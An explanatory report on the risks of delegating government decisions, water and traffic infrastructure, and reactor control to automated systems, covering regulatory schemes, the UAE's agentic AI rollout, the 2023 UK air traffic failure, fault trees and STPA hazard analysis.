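# Delegating government administration, city infrastructure and nuclear reactor control to automated decision systems: risks and safety requirements

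## What is handed over, and how far it has gone

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions or issues commands that take effect without a person deciding each case. Tax offices use such systems to assess returns, cities use them to time traffic lights, and nuclear plants use them to shut down a reactor when a reading goes outside set limits. Some follow rules that people wrote, while others are learned, meaning that developers fitted them to data. A program that drafts decisions for an official to approve doesn't meet this definition, but it comes close if the official approves every draft regardless of its content.

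Delegation and artificial intelligence (AI) overlap only in part, though public debate tends to treat them as one subject. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, used a fixed averaging rule and no machine learning.

### The loop

All these systems run the same loop. They measure something, use the measurement to decide what to do, act, and observe the result, which informs the next decision.

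In a benefit office, the software reads a claimant's income from payroll records, works out the entitlement and pays it. The result shows up in the next month's records or in an appeal. In a traffic network, detectors at a junction count the waiting vehicles, a controller lengthens the green light on the busy road, and the next counts show whether the queue has shrunk. In a reactor, instruments measure the power level and a controller compares it with the level the operators want. The controller then moves the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction, and the instruments measure the power again.

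The loops differ most in the last step, feedback. If a reactor controller moves a rod the wrong way, instrument readings show the error almost at once, and a badly timed traffic light produces a visible queue within minutes. A benefit office may never find out that it wrongly refused someone who doesn't appeal, because its records look the same as if the refusal had been right. Administrative errors rarely kill anyone on the day, but they can accumulate unnoticed for far longer than errors in the other two systems.

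### The terms

An automated system follows rules fixed in advance, while an autonomous one also responds to situations nobody programmed it for. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), makes this distinction. Its example of automation is the system that shuts down a reactor when a measured value passes a set limit.

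A hypothetical water utility serving 400,000 people can illustrate the other terms. It wants to use a learned controller to set its chlorine dose, where too little leaves germs alive and too much is poisonous. The controller has autonomy because it will still choose a dose when a storm brings in river water that no engineer wrote a rule for.

Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes, such as the dosing pump, the chlorine sensor and the computer that links them. It does not include the utility's billing software. Staff can correct a wrong bill, but they cannot undo a dosing error once people have drunk the water.

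The learned controller is a control system, which keeps a process running as wanted. A separate device that cuts off the pump whenever chlorine passes a fixed limit would be a protection system, which acts only to stop the process becoming dangerous. It may sit idle for years, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until it is needed.

Suppose the controller and the cut-off both read the same sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low value, the controller keeps adding chlorine and the cut-off doesn't stop it. The sensor is a single point of failure, meaning one component, rule, data source, supplier or person whose failure alone brings down the whole function. Adding a second sensor doesn't fully solve the problem, because both may read low if a technician cleans them with the wrong fluid. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts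 at once. Learned software can also fail this way, because operators may install the same model at many sites. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn of this risk across reactor facilities.

The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection instead of relying on one. The utility might use a pump too small to deliver a lethal dose quickly, the cut-off with its own sensor, and a storage tank that holds the water long enough for someone to test it.

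### Why institutions delegate

Some tasks have to be automated because people are too slow to do them. A circuit breaker must open within a fraction of a second of a fault, and a reactor trip cannot wait for an operator to read a dial and decide. These tasks have been automated for decades, and nobody proposes giving them back to people.

Government offices automate to handle large volumes of work faster and at lower cost. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) said it wanted lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster service from the largest programme now under way, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Kannan, writing in *The Indian Express*, adds that software can work around the clock in several languages and take routine work off officials, which matters most where an office cannot fill its posts.

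Consistency is the other common argument for delegation. In Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026), a partner at the consultancy EY-Parthenon says AI can apply policy uniformly at scale. But it also applies mistakes uniformly. A clerk's misreading of a rule affects only the cases that clerk handles, while the same misreading in software affects everyone the rule covers. Kannan calls the number of people or transactions that one error affects its "blast radius". This number grows with each stage an institution delegates.

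There is little evidence that the savings materialise, and much of it comes from suppliers, consultants and the agencies themselves. Half of the 36 countries surveyed for OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) said that evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings informs their decisions to adopt AI, yet only ten reported measuring any impact. Dubai Media Office also quotes the UAE's prime minister as saying that ministers' performance assessments will depend partly on how fast they adopt the new systems. This gives ministers a strong political motive to delegate quickly, whether or not a given function is suitable.

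### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Official statistics on AI use are a poor measure of how many decisions have been automated, because they count many assistants that make no decisions and omit older software that makes a lot of them.

The OECD found AI in use in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 countries, and in public services in 27. The figures mostly describe 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States. Staff used generative AI mainly to draft, search and summarise. Only 14 of the countries required a risk assessment before a system went live, and 11 audited systems afterwards.

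In the United States, federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, up 69 per cent in a year, by the count in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Nearly 60 per cent of those with a known status were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. Part of the rise came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425 largely because it changed what it reported, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

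The closest figure in the data to a count of delegated decisions is the 445 entries in the "high-impact" category, which covers uses where AI is the principal basis for an outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the data, told FedScoop that this test is extremely narrow, and agencies used it to remove 110 uses from the category. A person may still make the final decision in the remaining 445. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing the risk.

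Such inventories can miss automated decisions, as a German case shows. The finance minister of Baden-Württemberg reportedly said in November 2025 that AI systems were already processing 18 per cent of the state's income tax returns. Opposition members asked for details in a parliamentary motion, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Hoffmann and Weber, 2026), and the ministry replied that the figure was correct but that no AI was involved. A risk-management system had checked each of these returns, found no reason for an official to look at it, and let the assessment go through. These decisions were fully automated, but an inventory of AI would not have recorded them.

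### The UAE: targets and working services

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal with limited supervision, using other programs and databases. The announcement included the phrase "autonomous execution and decision-making".

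The clearest working example is AutoGov, which the emirate of Abu Dhabi launched in 2025, before the federal plan. AutoGov is a feature of the emirate's service platform, TAMM, and it renews licences, settles payments and books medical appointments before residents ask. It has saved users 17 million dirhams (about $4.6 million) in late fees since its launch, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s AI service Tamm to be made available to international governments* (2026). AutoGov fits the definition of an automated decision system, but it is an easy case, since most renewals have one expected answer and an office can usually reverse a mistaken renewal.

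Ajman, a smaller emirate, followed in July 2026 with the country's first renewal of a trade licence by an AI agent. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) describes the steps. The system notifies the business before its licence expires and directs the owner to an assistant in the government's app. If the licence depends on a valid commercial lease, the service connects to the municipality and guides the owner through renewing the lease first. The licence renewal then continues automatically. Officials called the transaction fully automated, but the owner still completes it in the app. The system also "requests approval" along the way, according to Aletihad's *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026), but that wording does not make clear whether an official grants it.

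Dubai's electricity and water authority, DEWA, has made the broadest claim. By 3 December 2026 it had converted all 21 of its services to agentic AI, according to the state news agency WAM's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026). The services described handle customer paperwork; they do not control pumps or substations. One agent matches refund claims against payment records, another checks building applications and passes its comments to an employee, and a third routes demolition permits to the people who approve them. The authority cut processing time for one type of infrastructure permit by 95 per cent and saves 4,700 working hours a year on it, roughly the annual work of two or three people.

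Less delegation is visible at the federal level, where the target applies. The first agents, launched in May, cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. They appear mostly to assist staff, judging by The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). In November the Cabinet approved a strategy, a shared platform called FedAI on which ministries will build and run agents, and a plan to open a single government assistant, Mira, to the public in March 2027. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the targets, including halving the time government operations take, but gives no count of federal services converted so far.

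The wording was also softer in the November strategy, which set a target of models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, services and procedures. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance-company executive, had already predicted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was achievable if AI-assisted services counted, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would remain constrained. If assisted services do count, the UAE could meet its target while handing few decisions over to AI.

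Headline percentages should be read with the same care. WAM (2026) reported in October that TAMM processes 95 per cent of requests using AI. But Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi’s TAMM handles 55.5m transactions, with 98% completed digitally* gives the platform's own dashboard figures, which show 187,400 AI-assisted transactions out of 55.5 million, about a third of one per cent. The higher figure most likely covers only requests put to TAMM's AI assistant. Ordinary rule-following software presumably handled most of the 35 million transactions that went through instantly, much as in Baden-Württemberg.

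### Cities and reactors

Fixed-rule automation has long run signals, pumps and breakers in cities, and learned systems now make some decisions on the street. Abu Dhabi has commercial driverless vehicles and opened a central control room to monitor them in July 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi launches first dedicated licence plates for self-driving cars* (2026). The vehicles drive themselves, while control room staff can follow their routes and speeds and coordinate emergency responses.

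Reactors routinely use automatic protection systems that follow fixed rules. Control by machine learning is still experimental, as at PUR-1, Purdue University's small research reactor. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say that the consequences of failure may be so severe in some uses that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI.

### The order of the steps

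For the invented water utility, assume that the learned controller will command a dangerous dose once in two years, and that a dangerous dose may reach customers at most once in 10,000 years. Everything around the controller must then stop all but one in 5,000 of its dangerous commands. Whoever has to approve the project faces the questions in this order:

1. Choose the function: may software set the dose at all, and within what limits?
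2. Find what could fail, including the single points of failure and the common causes.
3. Design for failure, so that the plant drops into a safe state, a condition that causes no serious harm.
4. Gather evidence that the whole arrangement meets the 10,000-year limit.
5. Keep the operators able to notice trouble and take over.
6. Introduce the controller gradually, check every later change to it, and be ready to withdraw it.

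Reactor operators, city utilities and benefit offices have each taken some of these steps and skipped others, and their record is the best available evidence of whether the steps work.

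## Deciding which functions may be automated

Before buying or building a system, an institution has to decide whether software should perform the function. It should start by describing the function narrowly, as one decision or one command. "Run the waterworks" is too broad to judge, because it covers both setting the chlorine dose and ordering spare parts. A narrow description can also treat the possible outcomes of one decision separately. A benefit office might let software approve claims but send every refusal to an official, since a wrong approval costs the office money while a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

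The institution must also check that the law allows software to make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project. Robodebt shows why this check comes early, since testing the software would not have made its debts lawful.

### Six questions

The answers to six questions then determine how much the software may do.

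1. How bad is the worst error? The relevant error is the worst output the software could produce, even if it has never done so in testing. A controller wired to a large dosing pump can deliver a poisonous dose.
2. How many people does one error reach? The count should include everyone served by other sites that run the same software.
3. How long before harm is done? Human supervision only protects people if someone can notice the error, decide what to do and act before the harm arrives.
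4. Can anyone undo it? A refund returns the money, but it doesn't restore a home that the person lost while waiting for it.
5. Is there a safe state? A licensing office can leave the old licence in force while it sorts out a fault. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.
6. Would simpler technology do? CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that technology should be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few unknown kinds of failure remain.

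Adding up points for each answer would be a mistake, because one answer can change the importance of another. A severe error may be tolerable if it develops over days and staff check the output every morning, or if a simple, separate device can always stop it. With such a device, the software can act freely within the limits the device enforces. But an institution should refuse to automate a function if an error would cause severe, permanent harm before anyone could step in and nothing simpler would stop it. If errors would be small and reversible, software can usually decide alone, provided someone samples the results and people can appeal.

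### Comparing with the present arrangement

People and conventional equipment also make mistakes, so it is fairer to compare an automated system with whatever does the job now than to demand perfection. The nuclear regulators give the example of work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. AI that replaces the operator might damage the containment, but this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the operator would otherwise receive.

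An institution can make this comparison only if it knows its present error rate, so an office that has never measured how often its clerks are wrong has to do that first. It should also decide in advance how much improvement it requires. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives a fictional example in which a company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, the company sets targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs.

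Average error rates can still mislead. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 3,000 of 100,000 claims a year, and software would wrongly refuse only 1,000. The clerks' mistakes are scattered, and a refused claimant who applies again may get a different clerk. The software's mistakes might all fall on people with irregular wages, and it would refuse them again each time they applied. If only 2,000 claimants have irregular wages, the software would be wrong about half of them, despite its lower overall error rate. The office therefore needs error rates for each group of claimants as well as the overall figure.

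For the water utility, the most important comparison is how often each controller commands a dangerous dose. The learned controller does so once in two years. If the present one does so once in 20 years, the learned controller makes the most serious error ten times as often, however much chlorine it saves.

### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The Canadian, British and US regulators sort uses of AI into four regions according to how much a failure would matter to safety or security and how much the AI does without people.

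| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
| **Failure has little or no direct effect** | Region one: most flexibility to deploy | Region two: less time for people to correct faults |

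Region four is hard because nobody can check the output in time. An engineer can spend a week reviewing a maintenance schedule that AI proposes for a safety valve, but when AI adjusts a reactor every second, a person who might in principle be able to verify each adjustment can't do so before it takes effect. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC leave two options for such uses: either the AI itself has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to contain its failures. The first is very hard to demonstrate, and the regulators say only that suitable verification techniques may come in time, so most projects today are left with the second.

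People may miss an error even when they have time to check. The regulators warn that an undetected mistake in a design or maintenance tool could also significantly affect safety, so these uses need robust verification too. Most established uses of machine learning in reactors give this kind of advice. The 2025 IAEA report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* lists condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as the classic examples.

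The model is a way of thinking about risk, not of quantifying it. It also depends on someone correctly judging how much a failure would matter, which is harder than it looks. The regulators give the example of an AI system that studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and works out which jobs the operator can skip. A mistake by this system can affect reactor safety, even though the turbine generates electricity and is not part of the reactor's safety equipment. Skipped maintenance can make the turbine shut down unnecessarily, which can trigger a reactor shutdown. The protection system then has to act more often, which gives it more chances to fail.

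CISA's generator example shows how easily an assessment can miss this. Its risk entry lists only the possibility that the company might replace equipment too early and waste money. The entry leaves out the opposite error, in which the AI misses a failing part, although that could be far more serious if a hospital or pumping station relied on the generator. Anyone answering the first screening question should trace how both kinds of error would affect the equipment and people that depend on the output.

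### Where AI sits in an industrial network

The December 2025 guidance covers operational technology in general. It uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Sensors, pumps and valves are at level 0, and the local controllers that drive them are at level 1. Level 2 holds the screens and software operators use to supervise one process, and level 3 covers a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks.

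According to CISA, predictive machine learning typically belongs at levels 0 to 3. Much of it is advisory, such as warning operators of an equipment fault or forecasting maintenance, but some modern local controllers also run small trained models to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they might analyse data exported from the plant.

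The guidance says that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, mainly because they are not reliable enough. An LLM can produce a plausible but false answer. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and engineers often cannot see why a model gave the answer it did. A more capable LLM would make fewer mistakes, but a safety function also needs evidence that failures are extremely rare, which is hard to produce when the model's behaviour is opaque and variable.

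The guidance, which is voluntary throughout, is less strict for other kinds of AI. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision) and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional control. But the agencies caution that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, which limits how much a human in the loop can achieve. The fallback to conventional control matters more when a process is fast.

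### How Canada, the EU and the United States grade systems

Canada's directive grades each system with a questionnaire, the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage a project scores determines which of four levels it falls into. The level descriptions use much the same criteria as the screening questions. A decision's effects are small, reversible and brief at Level I, and very serious and irreversible at Level IV.

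Under the directive's 2023 text, software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, a consultation draft from November 2024, kept this rule and added that people must be able to override the software at the lower levels. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

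The scoring has weaknesses. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A project with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no other points, would reach 36 per cent and fall in Level II. Real projects would score points elsewhere too, but grave consequences alone do not guarantee a human decision. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can make a project look safer than it is. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for protective measures has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent, which would take a project with 95 points from 56 per cent to 48, and so from Level III to Level II.

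The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and needs an outside conformity assessment. In the second, its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. High-risk systems are subject to requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to make the final decision.

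These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A private water company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it did not significantly change the design.

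In the United States, memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget sets the "principal basis" test for the high-impact category, and federal agencies apply it themselves.

### Where the schemes disagree

The three schemes give different answers for the same four functions.

| Function | Canada's directive | EU high-risk list | US high-impact category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic signals | Outside: not an administrative decision | Probably outside if the AI only improves traffic flow | Outside: cities are not federal agencies |
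| Setting the chlorine dose | Outside, for the same reason | Unclear | Outside if a city or company runs the utility |
| Issuing a benefit debt notice | Inside, unless the software only applies a rule set in law | Inside if AI assesses entitlement; outside if people wrote all the rules | Inside if AI is the principal basis; probably outside if people wrote all the rules |
| Moving control rods | Outside | Possibly inside, as a safety component in electricity supply | Outside, unless a federal body runs the reactor |

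Canada's directive covers any software that replaces or assists an official's judgment, including fixed rules, while the EU and US schemes cover only AI. However, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. A department could try to exempt an averaging rule like Robodebt's by describing it as a calculation. The better reading is that the directive would cover the rule, since officials had to choose averaging as a way of estimating income, and the guide includes rules that people developed using their own judgment.

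Canada's scheme covers a system even if it only gives an official a score or a summary, whereas a US agency can argue that such a system is not covered because the score was not the principal basis for the decision. The Canadian approach is safer because an official who approves every recommendation adds little protection.

It is unclear whether the EU list covers the water controller. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in six kinds of infrastructure, including water supply, as Addleshaw Goddard explain. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and Cuatrecasas report that functions which only inform or optimise do not count. A utility could argue that its controller only optimises the chlorine dose. But the Act's 2024 text also defined a safety component as one whose failure endangers health,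 which plainly describes a chlorine controller. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a utility should treat the controller as high-risk.

The nuclear regulators' model measures harm to safety and security, so an unlawful debt would count for little under it. Canada's directive has the opposite gap. No single scheme covers all four functions, and a function's absence from one scheme is weak evidence that it is safe to automate.

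### Four cases

Traffic-signal timing easily qualifies for automation if the institution defines the function narrowly. Software that only chooses how long each green lasts can cause long queues or delay an ambulance, but staff can restore the old timings within minutes. Showing green in two conflicting directions would be much worse, but a separate fixed-rule device can block that combination and switch the junction to flashing lights. The city may let learned software set the timings within minimum and maximum limits, as long as the software cannot change or bypass that device. The city should first check whether ordinary sensor-driven signals would do nearly as well.

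Chlorine dosing is a harder case because one error could do irreversible harm to all 400,000 people served. The time available to catch an error depends largely on how long the storage tank holds the water. Stopping the chlorine pump prevents an overdose, but it is safe only if the plant also keeps the untreated water that follows from reaching customers. A conventional controller that responds to water flow and measured chlorine may already do the job, so the utility needs evidence that the learned controller performs better, for instance during storms. If it does, the utility can provisionally approve it to set doses within fixed limits. Final approval depends on whether the rest of the plant can stop all but one in 5,000 of the learned controller's dangerous commands. An LLM should have no part in deciding the dose.

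A faulty rule for issuing benefit debt notices can affect everyone it covers, even if a single notice looks mild by comparison. There may be weeks to correct a mistake before the first deduction, but many recipients pay or give up without appealing, and a later refund cannot undo the hardship in between. The process does have a good safe state, because the office can hold back a notice and lose only some money or time. Software may therefore compare records and close cases where it finds no debt, while an official checks the evidence and decides whether to issue each notice. Asking the claimant for payslips is often simpler.

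Control-rod movement falls in the regulators' hardest region. A serious error could damage the reactor core and release radioactive material, and some faults develop too fast for an operator to correct. A safe state is available because inserting the rods stops the chain reaction, although the fuel still needs cooling. There is no good case for replacing fixed-rule emergency shutdown with learned software. Learned software could more plausibly handle routine rod adjustment, provided that a fully separate protection system can shut the reactor down whatever the controller does. The operator would also have to show that the learned controller doesn't trigger more shutdowns than the conventional one. Otherwise it would reduce the margin that the protection system provides, as the turbine software did.

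## Finding hazards and single points of failure

The water utility has provisional approval to let a learned controller set the chlorine dose within fixed limits. Before its engineers design any protection, they need to know how automated dosing could poison someone. They should begin by listing everything the dose depends on.

### Mapping dependencies

The engineers can follow the loop backwards from the command. The right dose needs the right command, the command needs a correct reading, and the reading needs a working sensor, cable and power supply. They then ask what each of those depends on in turn, and stop only at things the utility cannot influence. The map should include people and rules as well as machines. These are common entries, some of them from government offices:

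| Dependency | Example of a failure | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One power cut stops the controller, the cut-off and the alarm | Which devices share a supply? |
| Network | The controller goes on using the last reading that arrived | Does an old reading trigger an alarm? |
| Cloud region (a provider's data centres in one area) | Every benefit office loses its system at once | Does the backup run in the same region? |
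| Model supplier | An update changes the dose for muddy water | Can the utility refuse or reverse an update? |
| Identity register | A false record of death stops a living person's pension and health cover | Which services act on the register without checking? |
| Sensor | It sticks at a low value | What else uses this reading? |
| Shared rule | An averaging rule misstates every irregular income | How many decisions apply it? |
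| The one person who knows the manual procedure | That person is on holiday | When did someone else last carry it out? |

For each entry, the engineers should consider a wrong output as well as a missing one. A dead sensor usually sets off an alarm, but one that reads a little low may go unnoticed for weeks. The engineers should then map the backup in the same way and compare the two maps. Anything that appears on both could stop the whole function by itself.

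Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, counts everything a safety function needs, including electricity and compressed air, as part of the safety system. If the chlorine cut-off needs electricity to stop the pump, it can be no more reliable than its electricity supply.

Some dependencies weaken even when nobody changes them. CISA warns that a model can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, which could happen if the utility starts drawing water from a second river. Operators can also lose the skill to run the plant by hand, because they get less practice the better the controller works. The last row of the table therefore needs checking every year.

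### Many small errors become one large one

Central software can make errors happen together even when it doesn't change their average number. Suppose 50 benefit offices each interpret a new rule for themselves, and each has a 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average one office will be wrong, and the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 2,000. If the offices instead share one program, and its developers also have a 2 per cent chance of misreading the rule, the average is still one office, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all 50 are wrong at once.

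The single large error is harder to deal with, because an appeals body that could rehear one office's cases could not handle 50 times as many. It is also harder to notice. An office that refuses twice as many claims as its neighbours stands out, but when every office uses the same program, they all make the same error. If someone finds the fault, one correction to the central software fixes it in every office.

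The same pattern can appear wherever many sites run the same product, as it did when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024. It can also appear inside a single organisation that believes it has a backup.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that runs Britain's en-route air traffic control, lost its automatic flight planning on a public holiday that was one of the busiest travel days of the year. One valid flight plan caused the failure, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which reports a panel's investigation for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the aviation regulator.

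An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and forwards it to the countries concerned. Software at NATS then picks out the British part of the route for the controllers. At 08:32 that software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and this happened:

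1. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit point.
2. It rejected the first two candidates, correctly, because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match.
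4. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that nothing false would reach the controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on identical hardware. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures.

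Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a normal busy hour. The controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. NATS began restricting flights at 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 an hour by 13:00.

Restarting the software didn't help. A separate message system kept each plan at the front of its queue until the planning software confirmed it had finished with that plan, so every reconnection delivered the same plan and stopped the software again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and reached the site more than three hours after the failure. NATS waited over four hours before calling the supplier. The supplier's engineers understood how the two systems interacted and estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at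 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

The disruption affected more than 700,000 people. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* breaks the total down into 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of over three hours and another 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel put the cost at £75 million to £100 million. But it found no reports of safety incidents resulting from the failure, so the shutdown did keep aircraft safe.

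NATS's design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the supplier left out that logic, and neither company's tests found the omission. The 2018 version also had a different check that would have sent this flight plan to a person and continued processing the rest. The supplier's 2021 rewrite lacked that check, which NATS hadn't known existed. The CAA had audited neither version, because it thought they were unlikely to create significant safety risks.

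NATS defended stopping everything, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault. The panel disagreed and said the design should have allowed the software to set the bad plan aside. NATS later found in its own tests that the 2018 version could have done this, which supports the panel's view.

NATS's investigation also described keeping an up-to-date map of all its systems as "effectively impossible" and classed this as a minor finding, but the panel considered it major. A large organisation may well be unable to keep a complete map, but a single flight plan passed through only a few systems. An institution can map a path that short for each critical function and update the map whenever a supplier changes the software.

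### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one harmful event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A dependency map lists what could fail but doesn't show these combinations. American aerospace and missile engineers developed such methods in the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and the result was so low that the agency largely stopped calculating risks until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes this history and explains the method.

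The analyst writes the harmful event at the top and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst joins the causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if several must occur together. The analyst then repeats this for each cause, down to basic failures of a part, a program or a person.

For the water utility, take the harmful event to be a chlorine overdose that reaches customers. (Too little chlorine would need a tree of its own.) Two things must happen together: the pump delivers too much, and the cut-off doesn't stop it. The pump delivers too much if the controller makes an error (C) or the sensor reads low (S). The cut-off does nothing if its sensor reads low, its logic fails (L) or its relay doesn't switch off the pump (R). If both devices use the same sensor, the tree reduces like this:

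overdose = (C or S) and (S or L or R) = S or (C and L) or (C and R)

The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event. S is a cut set by itself because it satisfies both halves of the "and", so the shared sensor is a single point of failure.

Giving the cut-off its own sensor leaves six possible pairs of failures. In one pair, both sensors read low, and Stamatelatos and colleagues treat a cut set of identical parts as a sign of possible common-cause failure. Engineers estimate that risk with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that would also disable its backup.

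A fault tree for the NATS system could have exposed the shared software. When an analyst divides "main system fails" and "backup fails" into hardware and software causes, the same software error appears under both, so that error alone can stop both systems. Both companies argued that they could not reasonably have identified this flight's circumstances in advance, and the system had already processed more than 15 million plans without encountering them. But an analyst could have found the weakness without predicting Devil's Lake, by asking what would happen if the software could not process a plan, whatever the reason.

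A fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst thinks realistic. The usual probability calculation also works poorly for software. Analysts usually multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add up the results, which works if parts fail at random and independently. A programming error isn't random, because it produces the same failure every time the triggering input arrives.

### STPA

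Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed, so a search for broken parts will not find their causes. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

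A similar gap destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced false landing signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Leveson and Thomas's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. It has four steps:

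1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Find out why the controller, human or machine, might issue it then.

In the third step, the analyst checks whether the command would be unsafe if someone or something gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or held it for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. They apply to office decisions as well as to pumps:

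| The command is... | Raise the chlorine dose | Deduct a debt from benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Very little water is flowing, so the extra chlorine is too concentrated | The debt does not exist |
| Withheld | A storm has brought in dirty water | No danger to the recipient; the office loses money |
| Mistimed | The dirty water has already passed | Deductions begin before the recipient can reply |
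| Held too long or stopped too soon | The storm dose continues after the river clears | Deductions continue after the recipient has repaid the debt |

Each entry needs to state the context in which the command is unsafe, because nobody would build in a command that was always unsafe. The analyst records the entry even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work.

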